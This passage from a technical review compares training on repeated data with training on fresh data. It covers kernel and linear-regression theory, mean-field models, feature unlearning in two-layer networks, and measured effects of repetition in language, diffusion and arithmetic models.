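| Time *t* | Parts learned on fresh data | Parts learned on fixed data | Fresh-data test error | Fixed-data test error | Training error |
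|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | linear | linear | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40,000 | linear, quadratic | linear, quadratic | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 250,000 | linear, quadratic | linear, quadratic | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10 million | linear, quadratic, cubic | linear, quadratic | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

These values are idealised because the theorem is exact only as *d* grows without limit. With 100 dimensions, the changes would be gradual. The training error would already be falling at time 40,000 and would not quite have reached zero by 250,000.

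Ghosh and colleagues studied gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, each of which uses the whole dataset or the whole distribution. In ordinary training without momentum, the time *t* is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so reaching time 250,000 at a learning rate of 0.1 would take 2.5 million steps.

For the same reason, *t* = *n* doesn't mark the end of the first epoch. Ghosh and colleagues also used ordinary SGD to train two-layer networks whose first layer stayed random. They had 8,000 samples in 400 dimensions and used batches of 50, so an epoch took 160 steps. The learning rate was 0.1, and they used momentum, which carries part of each update into later ones and here multiplied the effect of each step by about ten. Each step therefore advanced *t* by roughly 1, and *t* reached *n* after about 8,000 steps, or 50 epochs. The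 three periods appeared in these networks too, although the changes were less sharp than in the theorem.

The theorem goes beyond the 2020 claim by Nakkiran and colleagues in one respect, since they compared only average errors. Until *t* reaches *d*^(*s*+1), the two models' predictions converge to the same function, so the models agree on almost every input as well as having the same average error.

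However, the theorem explains only part of the image results. In the theorem, both test errors stay flat while the training error falls to zero, so the fixed-data model matches a fresh-data model that isn't improving. The image classifiers, in contrast, kept improving on both kinds of data as the gap between training and test error opened. The flat period also disappears if *n* is close to a power of *d*, because the fresh-data model then starts to learn the next part just as the fixed-data model fits its training set.

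The min(*j*, *s*) rule is relevant to the developmental hypothesis because it treats training time and sample size alike. A model learns the linear, quadratic and cubic parts in that order as training time grows with unlimited data, and also as the number of samples grows with unlimited time, at about the same thresholds. The hypothesis proposes this kind of correspondence, although both cases here involve gradient training and neither involves a posterior.

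### When symmetry separates time from sample size

The thresholds for time and sample size coincide only because learning each part of the target requires about as much time as data. Ghosh and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem in which these requirements differ.

Suppose the target stays the same when the coordinates of its input all move one place, with the last moving to the front. A kernel can be given this symmetry by averaging the similarity over all *d* such shifts. Many terms in the target must then share a coefficient. In the linear part, for instance, all *d* coordinates must have the same weight, so there is one number to learn instead of *d*. More generally, the number of separate coefficients of degree *k* falls from about *d*^*k* to about *d*^(*k*−1), and so does the number of samples needed to learn them. The kernel still gives each remaining term a strength of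 about *d*^(−*k*), so the training time needed is unchanged.

Other symmetries reduce the number of coefficients by a factor of *d*^*α*, and the theorem covers *α* up to 1. The fixed-data model still learns the parts up to degree min(*j*, *s*), but *s* is now the number for which *n* lies between *d*^(*s*−*α*) and *d*^(*s*+1−*α*). The model fits its training set at about time *n* × *d*^*α* instead of *n*.

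In the example with 100 dimensions and 100,000 samples, shift symmetry raises *s* from 2 to 3. The fixed-data model now learns the cubic part after a time of about 1 million and doesn't fit its training set until about 10 million. Without the symmetry, it would have fitted the training set a hundred times sooner and never learned the cubic part.

Ghosh and colleagues showed that building shift symmetry into a kernel is equivalent to using the ordinary kernel with every shifted copy of each sample added to the training set. In high dimensions, this works as well as having *d* times as many independent samples, if the target has that symmetry. This result supports Sedghi and Nakkiran's view that data augmentation helps by delaying saturation.

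The result also shows that a model can learn more slowly on its training set and still do better on new data. Some earlier theories use training speed to bound the gap between training and test error, and conclude that faster training leads to better generalization. Ghosh and colleagues point out that this reasoning leaves out how long the two errors stay close to each other.

Symmetry keeps the order of learning the same but changes how training time converts into sample size. In the example, learning the cubic part takes a training time of about 1 million but only about 10,000 samples. If the same is true of neural networks, whose designs often have built-in symmetries, a given number of training steps would not correspond to a fixed number of samples.

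### Many passes in linear regression

The kernel theorem relies on the target dividing sharply into parts, each taking *d* times as long to learn as the one before. In real data, the variance of the features usually falls smoothly instead, often as a power law. For this case, Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025) proved how far reused data can replace fresh data in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*.

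They described the problem with two numbers, *a* and *b*. When the features are ordered by decreasing variance, the *i*-th feature has variance *i*^(−*a*), so a larger *a* means that later features vary less and take longer to learn. The *i*-th feature contributes *i*^(−*b*) to the variance of the target, so a larger *b* means that the first few features matter more. The labels also contain random noise.

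The model trains by SGD for *L* steps, each on one sample drawn at random from a set of *N*. Lin and colleagues put each sample back before drawing the next, which makes the procedure closer to Efron's bootstrap than the 2020 experiments were. They found that if *a* is at least as large as *b*, and the model has enough weights, the error beyond the unavoidable noise falls as

*L*^(−(*b*−1)/*a*)

for up to about *N*^(*a*/*b*) steps. One pass over *L* fresh samples gives the same rate.

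A rough calculation explains this limit. After *L* steps, the model has learned roughly *L*^(1/*a*) features, because a feature with variance *i*^(−*a*) takes about *i*^*a* steps to learn. Unlearned features contribute an error of about *L*^(−(*b*−1)/*a*). Learned features add an error of about *L*^(1/*a*)/*N*, because the model estimated their weights from *N* noisy labels. This second error is negligible at first but grows as the model learns more features, and it equals the error from unlearned features when *L* is about *N*^(*a*/*b*).

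Lin and colleagues used *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.5 in their simulations. With these values and a million samples, the limit is 100 million steps, or 100 passes. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, so it shows how the limit scales with the number of samples, not its exact value.

| Passes over 1 million samples | Features learned | Error from unlearned features | Error from noisy labels | Total on reused data | Total on fresh data |
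|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 3,200 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.100 | 0.103 | 0.003 |

Ten passes come close to matching 10 million fresh samples. By 100 passes, the error on reused data is twice the error on fresh data and has almost stopped falling. With many more passes, it rises. The limit on the number of passes grows with the dataset as *N*^(*a*/*b*−1), or *N*^(1/3) in this case, which allows about 10 passes over a thousand samples and 100 passes over a million.

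Reuse helps here because, after one pass over a million samples, noise contributes very little error and the model could learn many more features from the same data if it trained longer. When *b* is larger than *a* (but less than *a* + 1), the most important features are also quick to learn. One pass can then extract nearly all the useful information from the samples, and Lin and colleagues found that further passes do not improve the rate.

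In simulations, the error fell with the number of samples at close to the predicted rates, and multi-pass training matched fresh data when the number of passes was below a threshold. However, the theorem shows only that the two errors fall at the same rate, so one could still be a fixed multiple of the other. This is weaker than showing that the bootstrap error is small.

### How many fresh samples a dataset is worth

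In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) give a more exact answer for linear regression. They ask how much fresh data a single pass would need to reach the same loss as repeated passes over a fixed dataset, rather than comparing two runs after the same number of steps.

Write *R*(*K*, *N*) for the expected test loss, beyond the unavoidable noise, after *K* passes over *N* samples with the best possible constant learning rate. The fresh-equivalent sample count is the smallest number *N*′ for which

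*R*(1, *N*′) ≤ *R*(*K*, *N*)

Yan and colleagues call the ratio *N*′/*N* the effective reuse rate. If ten passes over *N* = 1 million samples reach the same loss as one pass over 7 million, the fresh-equivalent count *N*′ is 7 million and the reuse rate is 7. The rate would be 10 if repeated samples were as good as fresh ones.

This comparison differs slightly from the one Nakkiran and colleagues made, because each run uses its own best learning rate instead of both runs sharing a schedule.

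Yan and colleagues first studied the strongly convex case, in which every feature has at least some minimum variance, so the model can learn all of them reasonably quickly. They proved that the reuse rate is close to *K* as long as *K* is much smaller than log *N*. When *K* is much larger than log *N*, the rate levels off at

(average feature variance / smallest feature variance) × (log *N*)/4

where log is the natural logarithm. If all features have the same variance, this limit is about 3.5 for a million samples and 5.2 for a billion. If the average variance is ten times the smallest, the limits are about 35 and 52. A larger dataset can therefore bear more repetition, but the effect is slow, since a thousand times as much data raises the limit by only half.

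The logarithm comes from the learning rate. In this model, the test loss has three sources:

- what the model has not yet learned, which shrinks with more steps or a higher learning rate
- random movement of the weights from step to step, which is proportional to the learning rate
- noise in the *N* labels, which no number of passes can remove.

Training in a single pass requires a fairly high learning rate to learn everything before the pass ends, so the weights keep fluctuating around their best values. More passes allow a lower rate, which reduces this fluctuation. Once the fluctuation matters less than the noise in the labels, further passes improve almost nothing.

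Lowering the learning rate during training can also reduce the movement, even in a single pass. Yan and colleagues note that with a suitable schedule, one pass comes within a constant factor of the best loss any method could achieve. The reuse rate then has an upper limit that doesn't depend on *N*, so the growth with log *N* is specific to constant learning rates. This matters for the comparison with the image classifiers, because nearly all the 2020 experiments used a decreasing learning rate.

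In a second model, the benefit of repetition grows faster with dataset size. Each sample contains one feature, and some features are much rarer than others, like words in a language. The labels have no noise. In one simulation, the *i*-th feature appears with probability proportional to *i*^(−3.5), and each training step on it corrects its weight with a strength proportional to 1/*i*. The theory predicts that the maximum reuse rate grows as *N*^(2/7), and the simulations gave an exponent of 0.279, close to the predicted 0.286.

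We can recover this exponent by asking which features appear in the dataset. Among a million samples, roughly the 50 most common features appear at least once. The rarest of these may appear only once, and because its strength is about 1/50, the model needs to see it about 50 times to learn it. Repeated samples are therefore nearly as useful as fresh ones for up to about 50 passes. After that, the model has learned every feature in the dataset, and only new samples could contain others.

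In both models, the value of a repeated sample depends on the size of the dataset and the number of passes. An earlier formula fitted to language models included only the number of passes. Yan and colleagues also observed that larger datasets remained useful for more passes in language-model training.

### How the gap builds up during training

*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) calculates how the difference between reusing data and using fresh data grows during training. The model has a large set of features with power-law variances, but it can use only a limited number of random combinations of them. It is trained by gradient flow on *P* samples.

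They use dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics. It gives equations for a few averages that are nearly the same for all large datasets, rather than following every weight on one particular dataset. Some of these averages describe how the errors at one time relate to the errors at another, and others describe how a small disturbance at one time affects later errors.

Reused data differs from fresh data because the model has already adjusted to it, so a repeated sample contributes a smaller correction than a new one would.

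In the equations, this appears as a factor *R* that multiplies the speed at which the model learns each feature. For a model of unlimited size, a simplified form is

*R* ≈ 1 − (1/*P*) Σ *λ*ₖ*Rt* / (1 + *λ*ₖ*Rt*)

where *λ*ₖ is the variance of the *k*-th feature. Each term in the sum is close to 0 for a feature that the model has barely begun to learn, and close to 1 for a feature it has learned. The sum therefore counts the learned features, with partly learned ones counted as fractions, and *R* is 1 minus the ratio of this count to the number of samples. With unlimited data, *R* stays at 1.

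For instance, suppose the variances fall as *k*^(−1.25), the exponent in one of the team's simulations, and *P* is 1,000. By time 100, the count is about 150, mostly from partly learned features, and the model is learning about 15% more slowly than it would on fresh data. By time 1,000, the count is about 560 and the model is learning at less than half the fresh-data speed. As the count approaches 1,000, learning nearly stops. The gap starts out proportional to 1/*P* and grows gradually.

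This differs from the kernel theorem, in which the gap between the test errors is negligible until the fresh-data model begins to learn the next part of the target, mainly because the features are spaced differently. When each group of features takes *d* times as long to learn as the one before, a fixed-data model can finish one group well before the next begins. When the variances fall smoothly, there is always another, slightly harder feature to learn, and the fixed-data model always learns it slightly late. The 2020 curves, which stayed close but not identical, look more like the smooth case.

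*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) uses a similar model to study overfitting late in training. The label noise for each training example is drawn once, so every repetition of the example has the same error. Averaging the predictions of several models reduces the damage from overfitting and gives a lower loss than a single model for the same training budget. Bordelon and colleagues had earlier concluded that computing power is better used on one larger model than on averaging several. Both conclusions may hold, since averaging helps most when much of the error is random, as it is after a model has fitted noisy labels.

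### Models that learn features

None of the models described so far includes feature learning, in which a network changes its internal representation of the data to suit the task. Linear regression, kernel methods and random-feature models use a fixed set of features and learn only how much weight to give each one. This makes them solvable, but it leaves out much of what people mean by a stage of learning in a neural network, such as new internal structure forming.

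In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan extended their approach to networks whose features change during training. They found that after long training on reused data, such a network's loss falls with the number of samples at the same rate as that of a model with fixed features. Feature learning can still make a network improve faster during training. If this result holds, a network that learns features may therefore reach the limit of its dataset sooner, and diverge after fewer steps from the same network trained on fresh data. This account is incomplete, because in some feature-learning problems a network learns faster by reusing a batch than by training on fresh data.

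In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) analyse a two-layer network in which both layers are trained. The inputs are random points in a high-dimensional space, and the label depends on only one direction, plus noise. The network must learn this direction to predict well, so the problem is a simple test of feature learning.

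They find that learning and overfitting happen on separate time scales if the second-layer weights start small. Below, *m* is the number of hidden units, and time is again gradient-flow time.

Early on, at times that don't grow with *m*, the network learns the relevant direction, and training and test error fall together, almost equal. For a long time afterwards, while *t* is much smaller than *m*, the training error falls slowly, the test error stays about the same, and the gap between them remains small. When *t* becomes comparable to *m*, the network starts to fit the noise in its labels. The training error goes to zero, but the test error rises until the network does no better than a kernel method whose features don't depend on the data. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning, because the network loses the direction it had learned.

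A network ten times as wide would therefore take about ten times as long to begin overfitting, although one might expect it to overfit sooner because it has more capacity to memorise. However, the delay isn't purely an effect of width, because the calculation keeps the ratio of samples to weights fixed, so the wider network also has ten times as much data.

Montanari and Urbani compare training error with test error and don't include a fresh-data run. Their result still suggests that a fixed-data run would stay close to a fresh-data run while the network learns the relevant direction, because the network is in effect reducing the population loss as long as training and test error agree. The runs would then diverge before saturation, since the test error rises while the network is still fitting its training set. That would be an exception to the 2020 claim, and it resembles what Fonseca and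 Guidetti found when some of their labels were wrong.

Feature unlearning is also a problem for the developmental hypothesis. It is a distinct stage of training on a fixed dataset, but repeated exposure to the same noise causes it, so we have no reason to expect it when training on fresh data.

The calculation replaces the network's errors with random functions that have the same averages and correlations, so it is not a full proof, although Montanari and Urbani report that the results describe real two-layer networks well. They also prove two simpler results that support the long delay before overfitting. Their detailed analysis covers targets that depend on a single direction, so it doesn't yet show whether a network that must learn several features in sequence would learn them in the same order on reused and fresh data.

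## Repeated data in language and image-generating models

The mathematical models predict that a repeated sample is at first worth nearly as much as a new one, and that its value then falls at a rate that depends on the size of the dataset. Researchers have measured this decline most thoroughly in language models, because developers increasingly repeat the text they train them on. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Until 2023, most large language models were trained on each token only once, so their training was a fresh-data run. But larger models need more text, and the supply of text grows more slowly than the demand.

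### Comparing runs with the same token budget

These studies fix the size of the model and the total number of tokens it trains on, *D*. The fresh-data run trains for one epoch on *D* different tokens, and the fixed-data run trains for *R* epochs on *D*/*R* tokens. If *D* is 3.2 billion, a four-epoch run uses 800 million tokens four times each. Both runs take the same number of steps with the same learning-rate schedule, so the difference between their final test losses is the bootstrap error, measured in loss instead of soft error.

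Nakkiran and colleagues compared their runs throughout training, but the language-model studies mostly compare finished models. The learning rate falls during a run, so a model halfway through a long run is not equivalent to one that has finished a shorter run. Each combination of budget and epochs therefore needs its own run.

In an early study of this kind, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with between 10 million and 9 billion weights on web text. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion weights trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a test loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens. Further epochs helped less and less.

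They described this decline with a formula for the fresh-equivalent count after *R* epochs over *U* unique tokens, which they call effective data:

*D*′ = *U* + *U R*\* (1 − e^(−(*R*−1)/*R*\*))

The constant *R*\*, which sets how quickly repeated tokens lose their value, was fitted at about 15. One billion tokens would then be worth 3.7 billion fresh ones after 4 epochs and 10.5 billion after 16, and could never be worth more than 16 billion. Muennighoff and colleagues noted that the near-equality of repeated and fresh tokens at small *R* agrees with the deep bootstrap finding. They also acknowledged that in some runs with many epochs, such as 44, the test loss rose partway through training and ended much higher than the formula predicted.

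### What a second epoch is worth

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text more directly. They report cross-entropy loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. This is the average number of bits needed to compress each byte of test text using the model's predictions.

In one of their comparisons, a model with about 59 million weights reached 1.0308 bits per byte after two epochs over 25 billion tokens. The same model reached 1.0296 after one epoch over 50 billion fresh tokens. To convert the first figure into a fresh-equivalent count, they trained the model on four amounts of fresh text between 6 and 50 billion tokens and fitted a curve to the losses:

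*L* = *E* + *A D*^(−*α*)

Here *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and *A* and *α* describe how the rest of the loss shrinks. Solving for *D* gives the amount of fresh text that would produce any given loss:

*D* = (*A* / (*L* − *E*))^(1/*α*)

A loss of 1.0308 corresponds to training on 46.2 billion fresh tokens. The first epoch accounts for 25 billion of these, so the second was equivalent to 21.2 billion fresh tokens, or 85% of a fresh epoch.

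This percentage is much less certain than the losses. The curve is almost flat at 50 billion tokens, so a tiny change in loss corresponds to a large change in data. Raising the repeated run's loss by 0.002 would reduce the second epoch's value to 63% of a fresh one, and lowering it by 0.002 would increase that value to 112%. The measured loss gap of 0.0012 is hardly larger than the 0.0011 gap between two one-epoch runs at this model size in another of their experiments. Across a broader set of models, the second epoch was worth between 87% and 102% of a fresh epoch.

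Later epochs improve a model much less. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model on 3.2 billion total tokens, drawn from smaller and smaller sets of unique text.

| Epochs | Unique tokens | Test loss (bits per byte) | Increase over fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 billion | 1.113 | |
| 2 | 1.6 billion | 1.115 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 800 million | 1.124 | 1% |
| 8 | 400 million | 1.161 | 4% |
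| 16 | 200 million | 1.280 | 15% |
| 32 | 100 million | 1.868 | 68% |

At 32 epochs, the loss on new text ranged from 1.4 times its fresh-data value for a model with 31 million weights to 3.8 times for one with 472 million. Training had not failed in the larger models, because their training loss was still falling even as they got worse on new text.

### How the damage grows

Muennighoff and colleagues' formula can't describe runs in which repetition raises the loss. In the formula, a repeated token is worth between nothing and as much as a fresh token, so the predicted loss is never higher after several epochs than after one. Of Chai and Xiong's 80 repeated runs that can be compared with a single epoch over the same unique text, 21 ended with a higher loss.

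Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, proposed a different formula. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion weights for up to 16 epochs. Using only the one-epoch runs, they fitted a standard formula that predicts loss from the number of weights *N* and the number of tokens. They then used it to predict the loss of the repeated runs as if every token were fresh, and treated the difference from the measured loss as the damage from repetition. The result was

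*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/(*UR*)^*β* + *P* (*R* − 1)^*δ* (*N*/*U*^*γ*)^*κ*

The first three terms give the loss predicted for *UR* fresh tokens. The last term is the damage, where *P* sets the overall size and the exponents set how fast it grows. A repeated token reduces the third term exactly as a fresh token would, but it also adds to the damage. The loss rises once the damage grows faster than the third term shrinks.

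The fitted value of *δ* was about 1.68, so the damage grew faster than the number of extra epochs. Going from 2 epochs to 16 over the same text multiplies the extra epochs by 15 and the damage by about 93. Having more unique text reduced the damage, while doubling the number of weights multiplied it by about 2.5.

In their runs on repeated data, the older formula accounted for 58% of the variation in loss and the new one for over 99%. The new one has more adjustable constants, but a simpler version with a single constant for the damage still accounted for 95%. It also fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs better than the older formula did.

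However, the steep growth with epochs is less well established than the growth with model size. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted their formula to Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, *δ* was only 1.04, so the damage grew almost in proportion to the number of extra epochs. Chai and Xiong found something similar. In their main set of experiments, the extra loss in bits per byte was about

0.0203 × *z*^1.07, where *z* = (*R* − 1)*N*/*U*

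and *N* counts all the model's weights. The damage still climbs steeply when the total budget is fixed, because each increase in *R* also reduces *U*. Suppose a model trains on 20 tokens per weight. Four epochs leave 5 unique tokens per weight, so *z* is 0.6 and the extra loss is about 0.01. Sixteen epochs leave only 1.25 unique tokens per weight, so *z* is 12 and the extra loss is about 0.29.

The same calculation explains why four epochs looked harmless in 2023, but four is not a fixed limit. Chai and Xiong estimated that the average value of repeated tokens falls to half that of fresh ones after four to five epochs in models trained on up to 20 tokens per weight, and after about ten in models trained on 300.

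### Larger models and the same text

The effect of model size is clearest when models of different sizes train repeatedly on the same text. Chai and Xiong trained models of eight sizes on one billion tokens of web text. The table gives the test loss, in bits per byte, for two of them.

| Epochs over 1 billion tokens | 59 million weights | 2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.134 | 1.054 |
| 2 | 1.093 | 0.989 |
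| 4 | 1.067 | 0.964 |
| 8 | 1.051 | 1.009 |
| 16 | 1.044 | 1.174 |
| 32 | 1.040 | 1.550 |

The larger model did best after about four epochs. By 16 epochs it was worse than after one, while the smaller model was still improving at 32. If training steps are converted into an equivalent number of fresh samples, the larger model's count rises for about four epochs and then falls below the billion tokens it started with. A Bayesian learner's sample size never falls, so once the count starts falling, it can't serve as the sample size of a corresponding posterior.

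Larger models can sometimes repeat their data as many times as smaller ones. Chai and Xiong trained models with 23 million to 1.2 billion weights on web text, giving each model 2.5 unique tokens per weight, and the best number of epochs stayed close to four. This fits Montanari and Urbani's analysis of two-layer networks, in which a network ten times as wide, with ten times as much data, took ten times as long to overfit. With a fixed batch size, that is the same number of epochs.

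Repetition can also mislead developers who use small experiments to choose a mixture of texts. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) combined a small, high-quality collection of Wikipedia articles with a large supply of web text. The best number of times to repeat the Wikipedia text was similar for all model sizes in short runs, but varied with model size in long runs.

For the largest model, with 1.17 billion weights, the best share of web text estimated from a run on a sixteenth of the intended number of tokens was off by 85 percentage points. Shrinking both collections by the same factor, so that the small run repeated the articles as often as the full run would, reduced the error to 10 points. Matching repeats made the prediction worse for the smallest model, so the number of repeats isn't the only thing that matters.

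### Reducing the damage

Repetition does less damage when something makes the training text harder to memorise. Lovelace and colleagues tested weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Raising it to ten times the usual strength reduced the damage by about 70%. The stronger decay also raised the loss of one-epoch runs, so it helped only in runs that repeated the data enough.

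Text has no obvious equivalent of cropping or flipping a photograph, but a program can vary how it splits words into tokens, so that a language model sees the same text in a slightly different form on each pass. Chai and Xiong found that varying the splits raised the loss by 0.021 bits per byte at one epoch and lowered it by 0.154 at sixteen. Sedghi and Nakkiran described the same trade-off for stronger image augmentation.

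Neural force fields are a cleaner case because the augmentation uses an exact symmetry. The networks in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* predict the energy of a molecule and the force on each atom. Rotating the molecule rotates the forces and leaves the energy unchanged, so rotated copies are correct new examples. The fixed-data runs trained for 100 epochs on 1% of the full set of 34 million examples, so they processed as many examples as one pass over the full set.

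In one-pass training, the loss of a network with no built-in symmetry fell roughly as computing power to the power −0.14, so ten times as much computing power cut the loss by about 28%. On the repeated 1%, the same kind of network needed augmentation to stay on this trend beyond the early epochs. With augmentation, its exponent and constant were almost the same as in one-pass training. eSEN, a network whose design builds in the effect of rotation, also stayed on its own one-pass trend over the 100 epochs. In Ghosh and colleagues' theorem for kernel methods, augmentation works as well as built-in symmetry. In the force-field experiments, however, eSEN's loss fell much faster than the augmented network's, roughly as computing power to the power −0.4, so the gap between them kept growing. These experiments compared the best loss reached at each level of computing power, so they don't show that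 individual pairs of runs matched step by step.

The spacing of repeats also matters. Usually, a model trains on the whole dataset before repeating any of it. When Chai and Xiong instead repeated each portion several times in a row before moving on, the test loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, even though the model trained on the same tokens equally often. Yet the gap between its loss on new text and on text it had trained on nearly disappeared, so a small gap is a poor sign that a fixed-data run matches a fresh-data one.

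### When diffusion models start to memorise

Memorisation is visible in a diffusion model's output, because a model that fits its training set perfectly can only reproduce its training images. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) studied when memorisation begins. They trained models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces and generated 10,000 images at various points in training.

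They judged quality by comparing the statistics of the generated images with those of real photographs outside the training set. To detect copying, they measured the distance from each generated image to its two nearest training images, and counted the image as memorised if the nearest was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

Models began producing good images after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of training photographs *n*, and began producing memorised images after about 300*n* steps. With 1,000 photographs, a model would produce good images without copying from about step 100,000 to step 300,000, and with 10,000 this period would last until about step 3 million. The training and test losses were almost identical at first, then the test loss rose while the training loss kept falling. The time at which they split was also proportional to *n*.

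Memorisation begins later on larger datasets, and not only because they take more steps to go through. With the batches of 512 that Bonnaire and colleagues used for most sizes, 300*n* steps is about 150,000 epochs for any *n*, so memorisation could have begun after a fixed number of repeats. To test this, they trained models that used every photograph at every step. After the same number of steps, all these models had seen each photograph equally often, but those with more photographs still began to memorise later, in proportion to *n*.

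Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to networks learning smooth functions first. The smooth part of what a diffusion model has to learn is nearly the same for any sample of faces, but the sharp details that distinguish one training set from another take time proportional to *n* to learn. The kernel theorem has a similar delay because each sample's influence on the model shrinks as 1/*n*.

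Doubling the network's width halved both the time needed to produce good images and the time to memorisation, so the ratio between them stayed the same. Wider networks therefore memorise a given set of photographs faster, as wider language models do with a given text, but here width speeds up useful learning equally.

These experiments had no fresh-data run, so they don't measure the bootstrap error directly. But all the models began producing good images at the same step, and the size of each model's dataset determined when it later diverged from the shared trajectory. Nakkiran and colleagues saw the same pattern in image classifiers, which followed the fresh-data curve for longer when the training set was larger.

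### Why the match ends earlier than in image classifiers

The image classifiers performed similarly to counterparts trained on fresh data until they had almost fitted their training sets. Language and diffusion models can stop matching their fresh-data counterparts much earlier, when their training loss can still fall a lot further.

Part of the difference may come from the metrics used. The language studies compare test loss, and in the 2020 experiments the classifiers' test losses diverged too, even though their soft errors stayed close. The choice of metric matters especially for text because the next word is often uncertain. Suppose one word follows a certain kind of phrase 80% of the time and another follows it 20% of the time, like the noisy labels in the earlier example. A model trained on fresh text then has a soft error of 0.32 and a cross-entropy loss of 0.50. A model that has memorised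 particular sentences might give 0.99 to whichever word followed the most similar phrase in its training text. Its soft error would be almost the same, at 0.324, but its loss would be nearly three times as high, at 1.48.

The results of the diffusion experiments also depend on the measure. Test loss began to rise before the models produced any copies of training images, while image quality stayed about the same. The useful stage of training therefore appears longer when judged only by the generated images than when judged by test loss.

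The choice of measure is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The main classifier experiments used augmentation, which language-model training usually lacks, and the image labels contained little randomness to memorise. Model size also seems to have mattered less for the classifiers. The fully connected network D-FC had over 20,000 weights for each training image, yet its soft error stayed close to that of the same network trained on fresh data. A photograph holds far more information than a token, so weights per image and weights per token aren't directly comparable. Scoring language models trained on repeated data by soft error as well as loss would show how much of the gap comes from overconfidence and how much from worse predictions.

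## Tasks where reuse beats fresh data or learning continues after the training set is fitted

In the experiments on image classifiers and language models, training on a repeated sample helped at most about as much as training on a fresh one. On some other tasks, a network learns more from repeated samples than from an equal number of fresh ones, which makes the bootstrap error negative.

### Arithmetic from repeated examples

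Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained transformers to compute the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers, the product of two numbers modulo 67 (the remainder after dividing by 67), and the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix. A program can generate any number of these problems, so the researchers could choose how many distinct ones each model saw. In the first two tasks the numbers went up to a million, which allows a trillion pairs, so a fresh-data run almost never repeated a pair.

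The table gives their multiplication results after 600 million training examples, counting repeats. With batches of 64, every model trained for about 9.4 million steps.

| Distinct problems | Average uses of each | Average test accuracy | Models reaching 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
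| Unlimited | 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

The models trained on fresh data answered 0 to every problem, which is right about 3% of the time. Models trained on 10 million distinct problems or fewer overfitted. Between these extremes, accuracy rose in sudden steps, with long plateaus at about 51% and 99%, so the averages combine models that had reached different plateaus. When Charton and Kempe extended training to 2 billion examples, 5 of 19 models with 100 million distinct problems learned the task, but still no model with unlimited problems did.

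The GCD results look similar. After a billion examples, models trained on 25 million distinct problems gave the right answer for 62 of the GCDs from 1 to 100, while models trained on fresh data did so for only 27. This score counts every GCD equally, even though about 61% of random pairs have a GCD of 1 and fewer than one pair in a thousand has a GCD of 30, so the gap in ordinary test error would be much smaller. The multiplication results don't have this problem, because the answers are almost equally common.

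A model can also benefit from repeating a tiny part of its data. Charton and Kempe drew a quarter of the training examples for the GCD task from a fixed set of 50,000 and generated the rest fresh. Each of the 50,000 appeared about 3,000 times, and the models learned 67 GCDs on average, compared with 25 on fresh data alone. Choosing easier or more informative problems to repeat made little difference. Mixing the repeated and new problems within each batch mattered a lot. In a similar experiment that put them in separate batches, no model learned more than 15 GCDs.

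These results rule out a general law that equal numbers of steps give equal test error. They don't contradict Nakkiran and colleagues' 2020 claim, which was about image classification. They also fit poorly with the developmental hypothesis. On average, extra samples can't make a Bayesian learner worse if its assumptions about the data are correct, so a posterior based on 600 million distinct problems should do at least as well as one based on 25 million. The fresh-data runs had more information but did worse, so the obstacle was in the optimization.

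### Why a second step on the same batch can help

Theorists have found one reason why reuse can help by studying targets that depend on a single direction in the input. Let *x* be a list of *d* independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and let *z* be its component along some fixed direction. The label is

*y* = *z*³ − 3*z*

To predict it, a network has to find the direction.

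Take one unit of the network, with weights *w*. It computes *h* = *w*·*x* and applies an activation function *σ*. A gradient step adds a multiple of each training input to *w*, in proportion to *y* *σ*′(*h*), where *σ*′ is the slope of the activation function. The movement of *w* towards the right direction is therefore proportional to the average of *y* *σ*′(*h*) *z*. The weights start out random, so *h* reveals almost nothing about *z*, and the average splits into a product:

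E[*y* *σ*′(*h*) *z*] ≈ E[*σ*′(*h*)] × E[*yz*]

For this target, E[*yz*] = E[*z*⁴] − 3E[*z*²] = 3 − 3 = 0, so the step makes almost no progress. A second step on a new batch has the same problem. The weights have changed, but *h* still carries almost no information about *z* on inputs the unit hasn't been trained on. A fresh-data run has to rely on the slight chance alignment between its initial weights and the right direction, and this alignment grows very slowly.

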